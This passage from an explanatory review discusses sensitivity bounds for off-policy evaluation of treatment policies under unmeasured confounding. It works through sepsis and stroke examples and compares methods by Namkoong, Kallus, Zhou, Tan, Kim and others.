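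The run without confounding still left room for doubt, because a Γ of 1.7 means a gap of only about 13 points between treatment rates, which many clinicians would find believable. An analyst who agreed with them would have to treat a real benefit as unproven, even though the data were unconfounded. This drawback comes from planning for the worst case, and no improvement in the bound could remove it completely.

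Both simulations also had confounding that made the policy under study look better than it was. The bounds would still be valid if doctors had instead given the sickest patients antibiotics sooner, but the simulations don't test how useful the bounds would be in that case.

### Too few matching patients

After the first step, the simulated sepsis doctors chose the optimal action 85% of the time and otherwise switched the vasopressors on or off, for reasons unrelated to the patient's hidden health. Each later step could therefore multiply a patient's weight by at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, and the four later steps together by less than 2. Namkoong and colleagues say they ensured this overlap between the doctors' actions and those of the evaluated policy, which makes evaluation easier.

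A reviewer of Namkoong and colleagues' paper doubted that real hospitals would provide the data the method needs. If staff follow a protocol strictly, the records contain only the actions it prescribes, so there is no overlap with any policy with different actions. If they don't follow it strictly, unrecorded facts probably influence more than one of their decisions. After reading the reply, the reviewer still thought the concern was real but accepted that it does not always apply, and moved to a weak recommendation to accept.

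The objection is weaker if the new policy changes only the first decision and then follows the hospital's existing protocol, because the later decisions then overlap completely. But the 2018 method is sufficient for a change to a single decision. An analyst needs the 2020 method when the new policy also departs from the protocol later on, and then some doctors must have departed from it too, for reasons such as staffing or habit that had nothing to do with unrecorded facts about the patient. The simulation included such departures by design, but finding them in a real hospital would take some luck or a detailed knowledge of how its staff work.

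Longer sequences make estimation harder, and Namkoong and colleagues found it difficult beyond about 10 steps. They note that weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, can make estimates much steadier but adds some bias. They haven't worked out how best to use these normalised weights in the regression for κ.

Even two decisions per patient can leave too little usable data for a reliable estimate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in Korea to evaluate a learned policy for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots. The policy chose from six options in the acute phase and again at discharge. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate, was 93.6, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee's threshold for a reliable estimate is 10%. The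 policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone for patients with an irregular heartbeat, but doctors had prescribed that option to only 2.5% of all patients. The few patients whose treatment matched the policy got very large weights, the largest close to a quadrillion.

By the same measure, the sepsis simulation would keep at least a quarter of its sample if about half of the patients started with antibiotics. The number of decisions matters less than how much the new policy differs from what doctors do, and a program that searches for improvements will tend to find policies that differ a lot.

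### A gain that passed the wrong check

Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, turned to fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts later rewards with a model instead of reweighting patients. The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, with a penalty for early deterioration. On this measure, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain was small, equivalent to roughly 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6, but it appeared robust. Rhee estimated that a hidden factor could explain away the gain only if that factor was associated with both treatment and outcome by a risk ratio of about 18. Rhee warns that the conversion used to calculate this ratio is approximate and probably overstates it.

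Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from facts doctors had recorded before treatment, including stroke severity, and rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), indistinguishable from zero. For disability after one year in 35,744 patients, the same adjustment turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

Severity was in the records, so this fault differs from hidden confounding, and a high design sensitivity would not have ruled it out. According to Rhee, the original reward partly measured how ill patients were when they arrived, and the evaluation wrongly counted this as an effect of treatment. That explanation is incomplete, because subtracting a prediction based only on facts known at admission lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. With perfect estimates, the gap between a given policy and the doctors would not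 change. The fall must come from errors in the fitted models, from the different policy that the program learned under the adjusted reward, or from both. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, and the original claim would still fail after correcting for it.

Doctors can find some faults of this kind before any patient is put at risk. Oberst and Sontag suggest that they read the charts of the patients for whom a model predicts the biggest difference. In their sepsis experiment, the model predicted that the learned policy would have saved about 100 of the 1,000 patients, all of whom had died. For one of them, the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, but a doctor with the full chart would have seen the danger at once.

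In their broader impact statement, Namkoong and colleagues warn that people may trust the bounds too much, which could cause harm if there is more confounding than assumed. For high-risk uses, they recommend a limited live trial after off-policy evaluation by any method. Such a trial could reveal a serious failure like the one involving glucose, but it would be much less able to confirm a modest benefit, since even the PHANTASi trial, with 2,672 patients, was too small for that.

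## When hidden factors affect more than one decision

The 2020 method allows a hidden factor to directly influence only one decision. If the factor influences every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which the actions have no effect.

### A coin flip behind every decision

In a medical example, a fair coin flip U determines before treatment starts whether each patient survives (U = 1) or dies (U = 0), and nobody records U. At each of T decisions, the doctor picks action 1 with probability √Γ ÷ (1 + √Γ) if U = 1 and 1 ÷ (1 + √Γ) if U = 0, as for antibiotics in the sepsis simulation. At Γ = 2, these probabilities are 59% and 41%. The actions have no effect on survival, so every policy has a true value of 0.5.

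To evaluate the policy "always choose 1", importance sampling uses only the patients who got action 1 every time. Take 10,000 patients and five decisions. About 345 of the 5,000 patients with U = 1 got action 1 five times in a row, but only about 61 of the 5,000 with U = 0 did. Their recorded histories are identical, so they all have the same weight, and the estimated survival rate is 345 ÷ 406, or 0.85. Each further decision multiplies the odds that a matching patient has U = 1 by √Γ, which gives the general formula:

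estimated value of "always choose 1" = Γ^(T/2) ÷ (1 + Γ^(T/2))

| Decisions (Γ = 2) | Estimate for "always choose 1" | Estimate for "always choose 0" | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

These estimates use weights that depend on the patient's earlier actions, as importance sampling requires. Using a weight of 2 at every step, because doctors chose action 1 half the time overall, would ignore those actions and give an estimated survival rate of 110% for five decisions.

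### How wide the bounds become

The naive bound gets worse at the same exponential rate. In their preprint, Namkoong and colleagues prove a version for any number of confounded decisions, which divides or multiplies by Γ once per decision. At Γ = 2, the factor is 32 over five decisions and 1,024 over ten. For "always choose 1" with five decisions, the naive bounds on survival are 2.7% and about 2,700%.

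The exact worst-case bounds are much narrower, and they take only a few lines of arithmetic here because no states are recorded between decisions. The calculation starts with the 85% survival among patients who got action 1 five times. It uses the hospital formula for κ to bound survival among those who had action 1 four times and then switched, averages the two groups, and repeats these steps for each earlier decision. At Γ = 2, the range is 50% to 96% for "always choose 1" and 4% to 50% for "always choose 0". The two ranges just touch, so an analyst would be right to withdraw the claim that one policy is better. But even these bounds, the tightest possible, are 46 points wide, although the doctors' preference at each step was slight. One reviewer of Namkoong and colleagues' paper suggested stating explicitly that the bounds would be too wide to use if every decision were even mildly confounded.

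In real problems, states are recorded between decisions, and policies respond to those states. Namkoong and colleagues can write down the exact worst-case problem for this setting but can't solve it. With one confounded decision, the quantity to minimise is linear in the unknown ratio L, which compares patients who received different actions. With two confounded decisions, it contains the product of two unknown ratios, L₁ × L₂, which makes the problem non-convex. The product is 0 when (L₁, L₂) is (2, 0) or (0, 2) but 1 at the midpoint (1, 1), and a convex function can't rise between two equally low points.

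Without convexity, a program that searches downhill may stop at a local minimum and miss the lowest point. This mistake is dangerous for a lower bound, because the reported worst case would be better than the real one. The duality argument that turned the one-decision problem into a regression also fails. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that even two to five confounded decisions would need new methods, although one reviewer had thought the extension "not too far" away.

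### Is a single confounded decision realistic?

The same reviewer could not think of a realistic case of one-decision confounding. The reviewer wrote that hidden influence might fade over time or be very small, but would not be exactly zero at every other step. The reviewer also asked how anyone could test the assumption or find the right step, and what would happen if the assumption were false. Another reviewer found the examples plausible but lacked the clinical knowledge to judge how often they occur, and noted that the paper gave no references for them. The meta-review recommended acceptance without mentioning whether one-decision confounding is realistic.

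Namkoong and colleagues describe three situations in which a hidden factor would affect only one decision. In the sepsis example, staff follow a protocol after a senior clinician makes the first decision. At a bank, an employee may screen new clients for fraud, and later decisions are based on standard logged data. In the third situation, a factor hidden at one step may be recorded before the next.

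The fraud example is the most convincing if software makes the later decisions, because a program can't act on information it never received. It also suggests that an analyst can sometimes confirm the assumption by finding out how the later decisions were made, even though the records can't confirm it. The sepsis example is weaker. Heart failure affects how much fluid a patient can tolerate, so a doctor who notices its symptoms without diagnosing it may limit fluids later as well as delay antibiotics at the start. The assumption would hold if someone diagnosed the heart failure and recorded it before the decision about fluids.

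In the coin-flip example, the bias depends on the product of the Γ values at all the decisions, so even small confounding at later decisions can compound. Four later decisions with a Γ of 1.2 each would add as much bias as one more decision with a Γ of 2.07. A Γ of 1.2 means doctors choose an action for 52% of one group and 48% of the other, a difference that few clinicians would notice in their own practice.

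### A check that works in one direction

Namkoong and colleagues argue that their method is useful even when several decisions are confounded, because a conclusion's robustness to confounding in one decision is "necessary (although not sufficient)" for its robustness to confounding in more. Allowing hidden factors to influence every decision includes the possibility that they influence only one. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as when only one decision can be confounded, so a conclusion that fails the single-decision test would also fail a test that allows confounding in several.

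Passing the easier test is much weaker evidence that a policy is better. Suppose an analyst of the five-decision example assumes that only the first decision was confounded. At Γ = 2, the 2020 method gives a lower bound of 64% for "always choose 1", well above the true 50%. The method still rates this policy above "always choose 0" until Γ reaches about 6. A clinician who correctly said that hidden facts shift the odds by no more than a factor of 2 would seem to have confirmed a benefit that doesn't exist.

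A test can also fail only because the computed bound is loose. The argument concerns the exact worst case, but the 2020 method gives a looser bound unless the confounded decision is the last. The argument is therefore strict only in that case, as in the autism simulation. In this example, the conclusion would hold up to Γ = 32 with the exact one-decision bound, so between 6 and 32 it fails only because the computed bound is looser.

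### Hidden factors that persist and hidden factors that don't

Methods that allow for confounding at every step existed before 2020. Namkoong and colleagues cite work by Robins, Brumback and others, motivated by HIV treatment, that models how much confounding at each step distorts the outcome. An analyst using that approach has to specify the size of the distortion, whereas Γ limits only the hidden factor's influence on the doctors' choices. Most later methods also limit that influence, using the marginal sensitivity model, and add assumptions about how the hidden factor behaves over time.

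Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study the average reward of a policy that runs indefinitely. They allow a hidden trait that stays fixed for each person (such as socioeconomic status), a new random influence at each step, or both. They exclude hidden factors that past actions can change, such as unrecorded pain that an earlier treatment relieved. They warn that without this restriction, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative".

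Even with the restriction, the computation is hard. Kallus and Zhou can check whether a candidate solution is consistent with the data by solving a linear program, but finding the extreme values is again a nonconvex problem. They search for those values with an approximate downhill method, which they demonstrate on a small grid world. The number of unknowns grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which would be about 17 million for the sepsis simulator. The setting is also a poor match for sepsis and would suit a chronic illness better, because a sepsis patient's stay has a beginning and an end, and the long-run average ignores both.

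Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, make the problem easier by assuming that each new hidden factor is independent of the previous state, action and hidden factor. This stronger assumption rules out both the coin flip U and undiagnosed heart failure, because each stays the same from step to step.

Under the marginal model, an analyst can compute the bounds one step at a time, starting from the last decision. For each recorded state and action, the analyst finds the worst average result consistent with the model's limit, Λ, and uses it as the target for the step before. For example, if doctors chose the action half the time and Λ is 2, the worst average is three quarters of the ordinary mean plus one quarter of the mean of the worst third of results. Standard regression tools can estimate both parts,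 even when the states are continuous. The bounds are tight if there are only two possible actions and may be loose if there are more.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that, under their assumption, earlier history should not help predict what happens next once the current recorded state and action are known. Analysts can test this, and the coin-flip example fails the test. Among patients who got action 1 at the fifth decision, 85% survived if their first four actions were also 1, and 26% survived if their first four actions were 0. In real data, such a gap could also mean that the earlier treatments had lasting effects that the recorded state does not capture. Passing the test would not show that the data are free of confounding, because a new hidden factor at each step would not produce such a gap.

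Namkoong and colleagues also applied their method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, to evaluate policies for giving fluids and vasopressors. An analyst can compare the ordinary and worst-case values to see how quickly a policy's apparent advantage disappears as the assumed confounding grows. Nobody knows the policies' true values, so the comparison can't show whether the bounds contain them. The independence assumption is also doubtful for these patients, because much of what doctors notice but don't write down will still be true at the next decision.

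### A convex solution for fixed treatment plans

*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) doesn't restrict how the hidden factor changes over time, so it allows a persistent factor like U. For each period, Tan compares patients who continued the treatment plan with those who left it, and limits how much the two groups' outcome distributions under the full plan can differ. The ratios for each period multiply together, as in the problem Namkoong and colleagues could not solve.

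Tan finds the tightest bounds by searching for cut-off values instead of ratios. For an upper bound, outcomes above a period's cut-off get the largest allowed ratio and outcomes below it get the smallest. Each period's calculation is nested inside the next, and every layer is increasing and convex, so the whole problem is convex. Tan proves this for any number of periods. The reviewer who thought an extension was within reach was partly right, because products of unknown ratios do not always prevent a convex formulation.

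Tan's result covers only fixed sequences, such as "always treat" or "never treat". With five yes-or-no decisions there are 32 such sequences, and none can include a rule such as "give vasopressors if blood pressure falls". The policies in the sepsis simulation are adaptive in this way, so the result does not apply to them. It also assumes unlimited data, and Tan leaves estimation from real samples to later work. Computing the bounds one step at a time, as Bruns-Smith and Zhou do, gives Tan's tightest bound only if the hidden factor behind an early treatment affects the final outcome solely through what the next set of records contains.

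Tan found that the bounds widen when fewer patients follow the sequence and tend to narrow when the records predict the outcome more accurately. Collecting better records therefore helps even if the hidden factor influences doctors just as much, because less of the variation in outcomes is left unexplained, and this limits how far the hidden factor could shift the estimate in the worst case.

### What newer papers add

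Some of the newer work returns to a single decision. The 2025 version of the paper by Jin and colleagues gives exact formulas for the worst-case value of a policy under the marginal model, and a method for learning policies that do well in that case. It also lets analysts use flexible machine-learning models for the intermediate estimates. Its applications, to preschool and job training, each involve one choice per person. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers using confounded data from one setting to choose a policy for another. Although its title refers to reinforcement learning, it models confounding in a contextual bandit, where each case involves one decision and one reward.

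*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the 2020 result foundational for sequential problems with a fixed number of steps, and describes it as limiting the hidden factor's influence at each decision. Namkoong and colleagues define their general model that way, but their computable bound allows confounding at only one decision. A reader who relied on the survey could easily think the 2020 method solves the problem of confounding at more than one decision.

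### Illnesses that the policy can't see

A reviewer of Namkoong and colleagues' paper raised a different objection, asking whether it is clinically sensible to propose a policy that ignores unrecorded illnesses when doctors take them into account. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, October 2026) answers part of this question. It studies runtime confounding, where factors that appear in the historical data are unavailable when the new policy is in use. For example, a hospital might know from later tests which past patients had heart failure, but not whether a patient who has just arrived has it.

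In this situation, the analyst should calculate the doctors' probabilities using everything in the records, and the new policy's probabilities using only the information that will be available to it. For the imaginary hospital, this calculation used weights of 1.5 and 3 and gave the correct survival rate of 70%. Kim and colleagues note that analysts commonly discard variables that the policy won't have. Doing so for the hospital would again give the wrong figure of 76.7%.

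Kim and colleagues also estimate how much a policy loses without access to these factors. They use half of the data to learn two policies, one with full information and one without, and the other half to compare them. Their rule of thumb is to collect an extra variable if the gain from it exceeds the cost of collecting it. Their test for whether there is any loss is unreliable when the two learned policies are the same, which could easily happen if the variable is useless. They support the theory with simulations.

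None of this works for an illness that was never recorded, which is the case the reviewer asked about. Kim and colleagues assume sequential ignorability given the full historical data, so they need the information that Namkoong and colleagues assume is missing. Ignoring an unrecorded illness doesn't in itself make the evaluation of a policy wrong, because the policy value is an average over all patients, including those with the illness. But a policy with a good average could still harm those patients, and an analyst could not check this without a record of who they are.
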